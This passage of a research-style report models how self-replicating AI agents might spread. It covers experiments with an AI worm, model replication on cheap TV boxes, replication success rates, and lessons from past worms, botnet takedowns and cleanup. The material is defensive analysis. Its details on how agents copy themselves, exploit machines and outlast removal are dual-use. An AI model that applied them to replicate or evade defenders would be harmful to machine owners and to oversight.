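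Even the figure of 500 requires each copy to have another vulnerable machine within reach, with a data-centre GPU that has enough memory for a 27-billion-parameter model. In the experiment, the researchers set up each machine so that the agent could reach the next target under a name it already knew. An agent on the open internet would have to search for targets. Both projections also apply only if nobody removes any copies, so they describe the first hours of an outbreak at most.

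### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested their adaptive worm on a much more varied network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave each machine a common, real-world weakness and ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human direction.

On average, the worm gained privileged access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the 33-machine network. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network exploited, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm found. The number of copies had a standard deviation of about three between runs.

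The worm spread much more slowly than the chain across four countries. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is a doubling time of about 38 hours, or an average of one new copy per existing copy every 2.3 days. It must have spread faster than this at the start, because a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets. Even its longest lines of descent averaged only 5.1 generations in the week, or up to 33 hours per generation.

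Not all of these copies could work alone. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics card, and it installed that model only on machines that had one. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests to an infected machine with a card. This let the worm use devices far too small for any capable model, but cleaning one machine with a graphics card could disable several copies at once, unless they could reach another such machine. Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine controlled the whole worm, since several could run the model.

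The worm also read published security notices during the run and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. This supports the earlier concern that b may not stay constant, because the number of machines vulnerable to such a worm could grow after its release.

Unlike a real attacker, the researchers avoided anything that would make the worm harder to notice. This made little difference to the results, because nobody on the simulated network was looking for it.

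### Cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman asked whether an agent needs data-centre hardware. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). Together, the boxes ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, at 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 1,000 English words an hour.

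The model was too large for any one box, since its 26 billion parameters take up 13 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The researchers therefore split its layers among the boxes, and each box passed its result to the next. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, points out that each box has to wait for the one before it. Adding boxes provides more memory but doesn't make the model generate text any faster.

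The researchers tested copying separately. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to get Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a PC with a powerful gaming graphics card. In this experiment too, the agent set up a different model from its own.

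The other experiment put eight Android devices, emulated on cloud machines, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, had to reach each device and install Llama 3.1 8B on it. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and 差评 counts 39 successful installations out of 40. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B both failed this test.

The test conditions favoured the agent. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), a summary of the debate over the study, the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices accepted connections without a login. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the emulated devices were too small for it. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security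 steps removed.

Zhou and Freeman estimated how fast such an agent might spread on real TV boxes from the boxes' speed and the amount of computing an installation takes. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, they calculated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one model. The expectation that the population would take days to double is based on this figure. Neither time has been measured, because no agent has copied itself from one real TV box to another.

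Failed attempts would add to that time. Qwen3.5-9B initially succeeded in 45% of its installation attempts. When each new instance inherited the work of the one before, the rate rose to between 61% and 84% over six generations. If a failure takes as long as a success, at 28 to 51 hours per attempt, the time per copy would be about 1.4 days in the best case (28 hours, 84% success) and 4.7 days in the worst (51 hours, 45% success).

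The improvement from 45% to 84% nearly doubles b without any change to the model. If nothing else changed, an agent that started with R = 0.6 would end up at about 1.1, above the epidemic threshold, provided its line survived the first few generations. However, the tests measured installation on hardware that the agent could already use. They didn't show that agents get better at finding or entering machines in the same way.

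爱范儿 also reports the study's estimate for a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which was made up mainly of TV boxes and had more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per model, that many devices could hold about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would match only about 40 H100 cards, a tiny amount by AI companies' standards. Such a population would be dangerous more because it was hard to remove than because of its computing power.

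### Are small models catching up?

Cheap devices can hold models of up to about 30 billion parameters if several devices share the work. Zhou and Freeman found that models of this size can already do many of the individual steps of copying themselves but make mistakes when they have to combine them. GLM-5.2 can complete the whole task but is far too large for these devices.

The researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. 爱范儿 gives that rate as 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The researchers call the date a rough estimate. It also assumes that general ability is a good guide to performance on this task.

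The results of Air and colleagues also suggest that newer models are better at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 attempts, while its successor, which has the same number of parameters, produced four in 31. Chance could explain a difference between such small numbers, but the rate of full control over the target also rose from 36% to 81%, which would rarely happen by chance.

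Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, despite having less than a quarter as many parameters. Each model made fewer than 50 attempts, so the difference could be luck. Even if the two are equally good, the smaller model needs one data-centre GPU instead of two.

Success rates on long tasks can rise sharply even when agents improve only moderately at each step. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each run. If all eight were equally difficult, an agent with a 6% overall success rate would complete each one about 70% of the time, and an agent with an 81% success rate about 97% of the time. A small model that already handles most steps may therefore need only a moderate improvement to complete the whole task regularly. It is hard to predict when this might happen, because a small error in the estimated reliability of each step becomes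 a large error over the whole task.

Guan and colleagues give another reason why small models might catch up sooner than general scores suggest. They argue that earlier tests underrated models that fit on one graphics card, because these models lack factual knowledge more than reasoning ability. In their experiment, the software around the model supplied some of the missing knowledge. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but the worm's spread shows that a model on a single card can sustain a long series of attacks, at least in a network where every machine has a weakness.

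Much smaller models are still far from being able to copy themselves. Saxton, an independent writer, ran a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small 4-gigabyte computer that already controlled home lights. The compressed file was 768 megabytes, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 gigabytes. The model generated about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the 26-billion-parameter model on the TV boxes.

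It passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two failures, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. An agent that makes such mistakes in a single step would be unlikely to complete a long installation. Saxton also had a four-billion-parameter version ready, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free. This was one evening's test with six prompts, so it is better evidence about memory and speed than about what small models can do in general.

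### Staged conditions, model size and visible traffic

Critics have objected that the researchers arranged too much in advance. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, instead took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

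Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 ran on its own server and installed a different, weaker model, which didn't go on to make further copies. The researchers acknowledge this in a statement quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about hacking also holds for the emulated devices, since they required no login.

Neither point applies to the Toronto worm or to the Palisade experiments, in which open-weight models broke into their targets and copied themselves. But in both cases the researchers had planted the weaknesses and given the agents the task, so Kurtzer's objection about agency still applies.

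Model size is a more practical objection, since even a compressed nine-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, more than the entire memory of one of Anthropic's TV boxes. The objection holds for single cheap devices, because the models that fit on them are too weak to replicate. It is much less convincing for computers with a data-centre card, where Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of attempts. The Toronto worm partly avoided the problem by keeping its model on a few powerful machines, so model size limited how many copies could act alone more than how many machines the worm could reach.

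Splitting a model over several cheap devices avoids the memory limit but makes each copy more fragile. 差评 notes that TV boxes in different homes would have to work together through household connections, routers and firewalls, and that losing one box could interrupt the whole chain. If each of 15 boxes were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time.

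Splitting the model has just as large an effect on removal. Suppose an infected machine lasts 60 days on average before someone unplugs, resets or cleans it. A group of 15 would lose its first machine after four days on average. Unless the group can replace the missing part of the model, the copy then stops working, even though the other 14 machines are still infected. Splitting the model across 15 machines could therefore multiply the removal rate by 15.

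Network traffic could also expose the agent, which Zhou and Freeman themselves count among the defenders' advantages, according to 爱范儿. The agent has to move several gigabytes of weights for each copy, and a model split across devices needs constant communication between them. Internet providers could notice both kinds of traffic.

Smaller models weaken the first part of this argument. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible household upload speed, sending 54 gigabytes of weights would take six hours, while sending 4.5 gigabytes would take half an hour. Half an hour is a small part of the 28 to 51 hours that installation might take on TV boxes. An internet provider could still notice a TV box sending gigabytes of data, because these boxes normally receive far more than they send, but it would have less time to react before the transfer finished.

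A copy split across several machines has to send data between them for as long as it runs, which gives defenders many more chances to find it. The smallest models would avoid that traffic, but they aren't yet capable enough, and more capable models need either a better machine or a group of cheap ones. The experiments can't show whether anyone would act on the traffic, because no defenders were monitoring the networks.

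### How long a copy would have to last

The tests had no defenders, so they measured only one of the two quantities in R. Owners didn't patch or reinstall anything, providers didn't close accounts, and the researchers chose when to end the experiments.

The results do, however, indicate how quickly defenders would have to act. To keep R below 1, they would have to remove the average copy in less time than it takes to produce another. The table gives the time needed to produce a copy for the three tests that allow an estimate.

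| Test | Average time for one copy to produce another | Conditions behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues: Qwen3.6-27B on data-centre cards | 54 minutes if every attempt works, about 2 hours 40 minutes if one in three does | One planted weakness per machine, next target within reach, no search |
| Guan and colleagues: worm on a mixed network | About 2.3 days, averaged over a week | Planted weaknesses throughout, but only 33 machines to infect |
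| Zhou and Freeman: estimate for Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes | About 1.4 to 4.7 days | Installation only, with no time for finding or entering a device |

For the agents on data-centre cards and TV boxes, these times are probably too short, because searching for targets could take longer than copying. To use invented numbers, if only one in 50 of the machines that Qwen3.6-27B tried were vulnerable, and it spent 20 minutes on each of the others, it would need about 19 hours per copy instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes. R would then be about a seventh as large. Better models would shorten the times again by failing less often.

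The hardware also affects how likely the owner is to notice a copy within that time. A data-centre card is expensive to buy or rent, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing, while a TV box may run for years without anyone looking at its software. An agent on TV boxes could therefore copy itself far more slowly than one on data-centre cards and still have a higher R.

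## How large is the supply of vulnerable machines, and how quickly are they cleaned up?

Owners and software makers affect both quantities in an agent's reproduction number, since patching can lower b and clean-up raises d. No one has measured either effect on self-propagating AI agents in the wild, but researchers have tracked ordinary worms and botnets for years.

### Worms that depend on one flaw

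A patch, unlike cleaning alone, makes a machine immune to infection, but only through the one security hole it fixes. A worm that can use only that hole has fewer machines left to infect as owners install the patch and as the worm spreads to the unpatched ones.

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. About 400 million systems had the security hole it used before Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April, a hacking group leaked a program that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit the hole. WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May, and infected about 230,000 machines, even though owners had had 59 days to install the patch. The dates come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI.

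That is less than 0.1% of the 400 million, but patching was not the only reason the share was so small. Seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins discovered a kill switch that the worm's makers had left in it by accident. From then on, WannaCry encrypted no new systems and spread much more slowly, so its final size is a poor guide to how many vulnerable machines were left or where the worm would have levelled off. The kill switch worked on every copy at once because they all ran the same program. Copies of an AI agent would also share a model and might share a flaw, but defenders could hardly count on finding one within hours.

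NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russia aimed at Ukraine, followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch was released, and used the same leaked exploit. It could also enter patched machines, using passwords it had taken from infected ones on the same network. Halstead and Righetti put infections at roughly 670,000, extrapolating from one Ukrainian expert's estimate.

Large worms have become rare. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worm attacks, which includes only two since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya. They attribute the decline mainly to better security. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, in response to earlier worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date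 users from 5% to 90%. Better email filters also helped, since most of the early worms spread by email.

The list includes only worms that a public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage, so it can't show that worms in general have disappeared. For example, it doesn't include Mirai, which spreads by itself among cameras, routers and similar devices.

### Conficker's slow decline

A worm that has run out of new hosts can remain for years on the machines it has already infected. Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Later versions of the worm also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and blocked Windows updates and anti-virus programs on infected machines.

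Early in 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over most of the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut the attackers off from most of the botnet, and they later abandoned it. The infected machines kept trying to contact those addresses, and the group logged the attempts. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs to follow the infection in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Because no attackers were rebuilding the botnet, the decline in infections mostly reflects how quickly owners cleaned or replaced their machines.

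Infections followed a similar course in each country, rising along a logistic curve, levelling off, and then falling by a roughly constant percentage each week. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch. Asghari and colleagues conclude that infections stopped rising because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They reason that the patches came too early to explain the turning point and the arrests of suspects in 2011 came too late. In the median country, infections peaked at about 0.1% of broadband subscribers, by an hourly count that misses machines switched off at the time.

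After the peak, infections fell by 37% per year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years.

At a decline of 37% a year, the number of infected machines halves about every 18 months, and an infection lasts a little over two years on average. The logs record only the net decline, so if the worm was still infecting some machines, owners must have cleaned machines faster than this. An agent that lasted two years on each machine would need to produce only one new copy in that time to reach R = 1. A model split across 15 such machines would run for about seven weeks before it lost the first of them.

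An AI agent would probably not last as long as Conficker. The worm did very little on most machines after 2009, while a language model takes up gigabytes of memory and keeps the processor busy, which an owner is more likely to notice. The machines that stay infected longest may also be too old to have enough memory for a capable model. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of the Windows versions it infected, so people with infected machines seem to have replaced them less often than other users.

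Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than in others (p = 0.54), but with only a handful of such countries, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that their centres had passed on the Conficker data, but providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

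A country's level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software together accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access to Windows. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies.

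They also warn against leaving an inactive infection in place, because it is a sign that others can enter the machine. Over six weeks in 2014, about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also showed signs of Conficker. Matching the addresses day by day lowers the overlap to 6%, still far more than chance would produce.

### What happens when an internet provider steps in

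Clean-up can be much faster. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied customers of a European internet provider whose devices had caught Mirai. Providers matter here because about 88% of the infected addresses the team observed worldwide were in home broadband networks, and only the provider knows which customer is behind an address.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the team randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, who saw instructions for removing the infection and could reach only 41 approved sites, such as webmail, banking and security tools. It emailed the same advice to another 40 and sent nothing to the remaining 43 for 14 days. The team also followed customers of the provider's cheaper brand and its business customers, who received no notices about such infections.

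| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and advice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked better than doing nothing, while email made no measurable difference. The team watched for another 21 days and reclassified any customer whose infection reappeared, so that devices that had only gone quiet were not counted as clean. The paper's text gives 55% instead of 58% for business customers, but their devices stayed infected longest on either figure. Çetin and colleagues suggest this is because businesses restart their devices less often.

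Mirai runs only in a device's memory, so a restart removes it. About 37% of the infections in the group that received no notice vanished within an hour. Of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier part of the study, only five showed another infection in the following five months, even though vulnerable devices in laboratory tests caught Mirai again within minutes of being cleaned. The team could not explain the difference. Many customers had misunderstood the problem, and some ran anti-virus software on a PC to clean an infected camera or other device.

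The median understates how long a worm has to spread from these infections, because R depends on the average lifetime. In the group without notice, 26% of infections lasted at least 14 days. These add 3.6 days to the average, which is more than the median of 66 hours. Under quarantine, the corresponding 8% add about 1.1 days. An agent that needed about 2.3 days per copy, as the Toronto worm did, could therefore stay above the threshold on devices that nobody cleans, even if most of its copies disappeared quickly.

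Quarantine also prevents devices that are still infected from infecting others elsewhere on the internet, because they can reach only 41 approved sites. These clean-up rates don't capture that effect. A copy of an AI agent would stop reproducing as soon as it lost the connection, although it could still reach other devices in the same home.

However, a provider can quarantine only the customers it knows are infected. This provider relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. On a typical day, the reports covered only around 10% of the infected addresses the researchers could see by other means. If a provider quarantines only one infected customer in ten, the average removal rate changes little.

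Customers can also leave quarantine without fixing anything. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,208 customers whom a provider quarantined in 2017 for various infections. Customers could release themselves from their first two quarantines by filling in a form, and about two-thirds did. Even so, 71% had cleaned up the infection during their first quarantine. Providers may be the larger obstacle to cleanup, since they bear the cost of quarantining customers and gain little from it.

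### Deleting malware by court order

Governments can remove malicious software without waiting for owners to act. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, which gives attackers remote control of a machine, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Most owners didn't know their computers were infected. According to the department, the Chinese government had paid a hacking group to develop this version, and the group had been breaking into systems since at least 2014.

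The French security company Sekoia gained control of one of the botnet's command servers in 2023 and found that it could tell infected machines to delete the malware. The FBI tested the delete command to make sure it would not damage anything else or collect people's files. A federal court in Pennsylvania granted the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI did not tell owners before removing the malware, because the hackers might have changed their methods in response. It notified them afterwards through their internet providers. TechTarget calls such removals common practice for the FBI and the Justice Department. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes a far larger operation,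 which disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices in the United States and elsewhere.

The PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States. Elsewhere, SecurityWeek reports, Sekoia left the decision on removal to national authorities because of the legal implications of changing other people's machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the software, and 10 went ahead. In those 10, the system sent 59,475 deletion instructions to 5,539 internet addresses. Since several machines can share one address and one machine can receive several instructions, neither figure gives the number of machines cleaned.

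Even where the authorities acted, PlugX could survive on computers that were offline and USB drives that were unplugged at the time. Deleting it also didn't protect a computer from reinfection, so the Justice Department advised owners to install updates and anti-virus software.

An operation like the PlugX cleanup would be harder to carry out against a self-propagating AI agent. PlugX had a built-in self-delete command, and its copies ran commands from whoever controlled the server. If an agent accepts no outside commands, investigators would need another way into each machine and a court's permission to use it.

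Takedowns could also be too slow. The American part of the PlugX operation took more than four months after the first warrant, and in that time an agent that doubled every ten days could grow from ten copies to about 40,000 if it didn't run short of suitable machines. Authorities could act faster in an emergency, but they would need cooperation in many countries at once.

### Rare exploits as the bottleneck to large worms

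Patching and clean-up gradually reduce the supply of hosts, but one newly discovered vulnerability in widely used software could increase it overnight. Halstead and Righetti studied how much more damage worms that encrypt, corrupt or wipe data would do if AI helped more people develop what they call elite exploits. An elite exploit works on more than ten million systems, lets an attacker run programs on them remotely with administrator privileges or higher, and needs no action by the victim.

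They argue that developing such an exploit is much harder than the rest of the work of making a large worm. Their main evidence is WannaCry and NotPetya. No worm of that kind had appeared for years when the NSA's exploits leaked, and North Korea and Russia then each released one within about ten weeks. NSA analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year developing the exploit that both worms used. By comparison, the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

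Market prices also suggest that ordinary hackers cannot develop elite exploits. Brokers who resell these exploits to governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for each one. Halstead and Righetti reason that if ordinary hackers could develop them, so many would be on sale that the price would collapse. They also used an AI model to search Google's record of previously unknown vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. This preliminary analysis found about four elite exploits between 2020 and 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. All came from governments, surveillance companies or, in one case, an award-winning security researcher.

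Some evidence suggests that building a damaging worm takes more than exploits. Anyone could use the leaked NSA tools, yet no hobbyist or criminal group released anything as damaging as WannaCry before most systems had the patch. Even WannaCry, which a state's hackers wrote, contained many errors. Reviewers of the report pointed out that a worm could do comparable harm by combining many weaker exploits, relying on some action from users, or changing its own code as it spread. Halstead and Righetti leave all three possibilities out of their model.

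The table gives the paper's central single-year estimates for different kinds of attacker. These estimates show why elite exploits matter so much.

| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given the exploit | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | about 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% |
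| State-level team of 100 | 33% | about 100% | 4% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 95% | about 100% | 3% |

The people most willing to release a destructive worm can't develop the exploit, and the states that can develop it have little reason to release one. Multiplying across each row and combining the results gives about a 4% chance of an attack per year, nearly all of it from states. If AI raised an individual professional's chance of developing an exploit to 25% but didn't help with the other steps, that group would add less than two percentage points. If AI made the other steps easy too, the group would add about 21 points. Halstead and Righetti think a model good at exploits would probably also be good at the other steps.

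#### The survey and the damage estimates

The researchers checked their own judgement by surveying cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts answered. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of these experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

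Survey respondents were asked to imagine a study showing that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and to assume that developers had released the models as open-weight without safeguards. Under these conditions, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The paper's separate calculation, which counts only the first major worm, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

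The medians were similar, but individual answers differed widely. Some experts gave a state-level team of 100 a 1–5% chance of developing an elite exploit, while several put the chance above 50%. The median expert thought there was a 60% chance that at least one experienced criminal or similar group would be willing to release such a worm, compared with the paper's estimate of 4%.

The damage figures are also rough. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, and at most about $4 billion. Their figure of about $10 billion for NotPetya relies mainly on one academic study, which found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at businesses further down their supply chains. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost, gives $2.6 billion. WannaCry had its kill switch, and NotPetya's makers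 had tried to limit it to Ukraine, so Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of either worm could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk. One was to keep models closed and train them to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give trusted defenders access four months before an open-weight release. The median respondent in both groups expected each measure to help, but several doubted that four months would be long enough.

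#### After Claude Mythos

Both rounds of the survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, when leading models were good at finding security holes but poor at developing exploits for them. Halstead and Righetti say this changed dramatically with Mythos in 2026. The median expert had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

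They did not think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos was public without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would reach it. The bottleneck they describe may therefore depend on whether and for how long developers keep such models closed.

An elite exploit would give a self-propagating agent access to more than ten million machines at once and greatly shorten its search for the next host. Many of those machines would still have too little memory to run a capable model, a limit that doesn't apply to a destructive worm. The increase in b would also fade as owners installed the patch, unless the agent could find another way in.

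### Does adaptation defeat patching?

Guan and colleagues claim that no single patch could stop their experimental worm, because it looks for a different weakness on each machine. It used faulty settings, reused passwords and published flaws that owners had not patched, and didn't need elite exploits or previously unknown flaws. It could use a newly published flaw within hours.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten common weaknesses, and each machine independently has a 10% chance of having each one. A conventional worm that uses one weakness can enter 10% of machines, and fixing that weakness everywhere stops it completely. A worm that can use all ten can enter 65% of machines, and fixing one weakness everywhere lowers this only to 61%. If R was 2 before the fix and the worm searches at random, R falls to about 1.9.

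Defenders in this example could still stop the worm with better maintenance that made every weakness less common. If they halved the share of machines with each weakness, the worm could enter 40% of machines and R would still be about 1.2. R would drop below 1 if each weakness affected fewer than about 4% of machines. Guan and colleagues are therefore right about a single patch, but their claim doesn't mean that patching in general is useless against an adaptive worm. Their network was also an extreme case, since every machine had a weakness.

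AI may also help defenders. Halstead and Righetti point out that the same abilities let software makers find and fix holes before attackers use them, but they consider the overall effect uncertain and expect it to change over time. Guan and colleagues recommend using AI to test an organisation's own systems and check patches automatically, but add that finding weaknesses is not enough unless someone acts on them quickly.

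Installation has often been the slowest part of patching. Patches for the flaws used by the WannaCry, NotPetya and Slammer worms had been out for about two to six months before the attacks, so writing the patches faster would have saved few machines. Businesses often delay patches for fear of breaking something, so AI would help more if it tested and installed them as well as writing them.

Finding security holes faster can help an adaptive worm for a while. Suppose researchers publish 20 serious holes a year in the software on a typical machine, and its owner takes 30 days to install each patch. The machine then has an average of about 1.6 published holes open at any time. If AI doubles the number of holes that researchers find, the average rises to about 3.3, unless the owner halves the delay to 15 days.

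This problem mainly affects agents that wait for others to publish security holes, as the Toronto worm did. An agent that could find holes itself might already know about them before they were published, so each patch would only remove one of its options. In the long run, thorough searching could also leave fewer holes to find, although new software would keep adding more.

Defenders can also limit an adaptive worm without patching anything, by dividing the network. In the experiment, every machine could connect to every other, and Guan and colleagues say that even basic divisions would have greatly reduced the worm's reach. Defenders also have more time than against a conventional worm, because this one made hundreds of model calls for each target, though faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time.

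AI may find and even fix security holes in a camera or TV box, but if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device, the owner has no patch to install. The supply of unsupported devices shrinks only when people replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

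## What happened to botnets after police and companies shut them down?

Police and companies rarely have the time or legal power to clean infected machines one by one. To stop a botnet, they usually target something all its machines depend on, such as the servers that send instructions, the internet addresses where machines find those servers, or the people who run it. Losing one of these can disable a botnet within hours, even though nearly all its machines stay infected. Whether the effect lasts depends largely on how quickly someone can replace what the botnet lost.

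### How a takedown works

One way to shut down a botnet is to disconnect the company that hosts its command servers. In 2008, network operators cut off McColo, a hosting company whose network carried almost nothing but criminal activity. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), a study of botnet takedowns, reports that spam fell by more than two-thirds. The botnets then moved to other hosts, and spam returned to its earlier level.

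Police can also seize the servers themselves. In March 2011, US marshals took servers belonging to the spam botnet Rustock from five hosting companies in seven cities, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). Rustock had recovered from McColo's closure, but it did not return after the seizure.

Defenders often instead take over the domain names that infected machines look up to find a command server. They can cancel a domain or point it at their own server, known as a sinkhole. The operators then lose contact with the machines, and a sinkhole also lets defenders count how many keep trying to connect. The logs of Conficker's long decline came from a sinkhole.

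Sometimes defenders can use the command server to switch off the malware. In April 2011, the FBI replaced the servers of Coreflood, which stole banking details, and used the new ones to disable the malware on victims' machines. The FBI later deleted PlugX in a similar way.

Police can also arrest a botnet's operators and customers, and seize or freeze their money. These measures may prevent anyone from rebuilding the botnet, though they don't directly affect infected machines.

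### Which botnets came back?

The table compares nine takedowns. The first four entries come from Nadji and colleagues, and the fifth comes from Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

| Target | Action | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| McColo (2008) | Network operators disconnected the host, and spam fell by over two-thirds | Spam recovered as the botnets moved |
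| Mariposa (2009) | Defenders took over the domains of a botnet with about 600,000 machines | The operators regained domains by bribing a registrar |
| DNSChanger (2011) | Police seized the servers controlling about 300,000 machines | Widely considered a success |
| Kelihos (2011) | A court order disabled its domains | New versions appeared soon afterwards |
| Kelihos.B | Companies redirected its machines to sinkholes | A very similar botnet replaced it in less than a day |
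| TrickBot (2020) | Companies disrupted its command servers | Police targeted it again in May 2025 |
| Emotet (January 2021) | Police took over its servers | Back in November 2021 |
| QakBot (2023) | The FBI and its partners took over its servers | Police targeted it again in May 2025 |
| Sality (August 2026) | Defenders cut off more than 15,000 machines | Too early to tell |

The Emotet botnet was back within ten months of what Fortune (2024) calls a massive takedown. The return dates of TrickBot and QakBot are less clear. Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists both among the malware police took down in May 2025, about four and a half years after the action against TrickBot and 21 months after the one against QakBot. Either could have returned much earlier.

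The date a botnet returns also doesn't show how many of its machines it recovered. The takedown only delayed the botnet if it returns at full strength, but caused a serious loss if it returns with a tenth of its machines.

Nadji and colleagues tried to measure how complete three takedowns had been. They used records from a large North American internet provider to count how often machines looked up the domains in each court order, then compared those counts with lookups of other domains connected to the same servers or malware.

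The Kelihos botnet sent about four billion spam messages a day. Lookups of its seized domains stopped on the day of the takedown, and the court order seems to have missed few domains used by known malware. New versions of Kelihos still appeared soon afterwards. The malware had a fallback that let infected machines communicate without the domains, which the researchers think may have helped the botnet return.

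Microsoft's takeover of the domain service 3322.org in 2012 was much less complete. Domains with known links to malware received almost 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had redirected. That year Microsoft also acted against a botnet built with the Zeus malware, and in doing so interfered with another group's sinkhole that was already cutting off some of the same machines.

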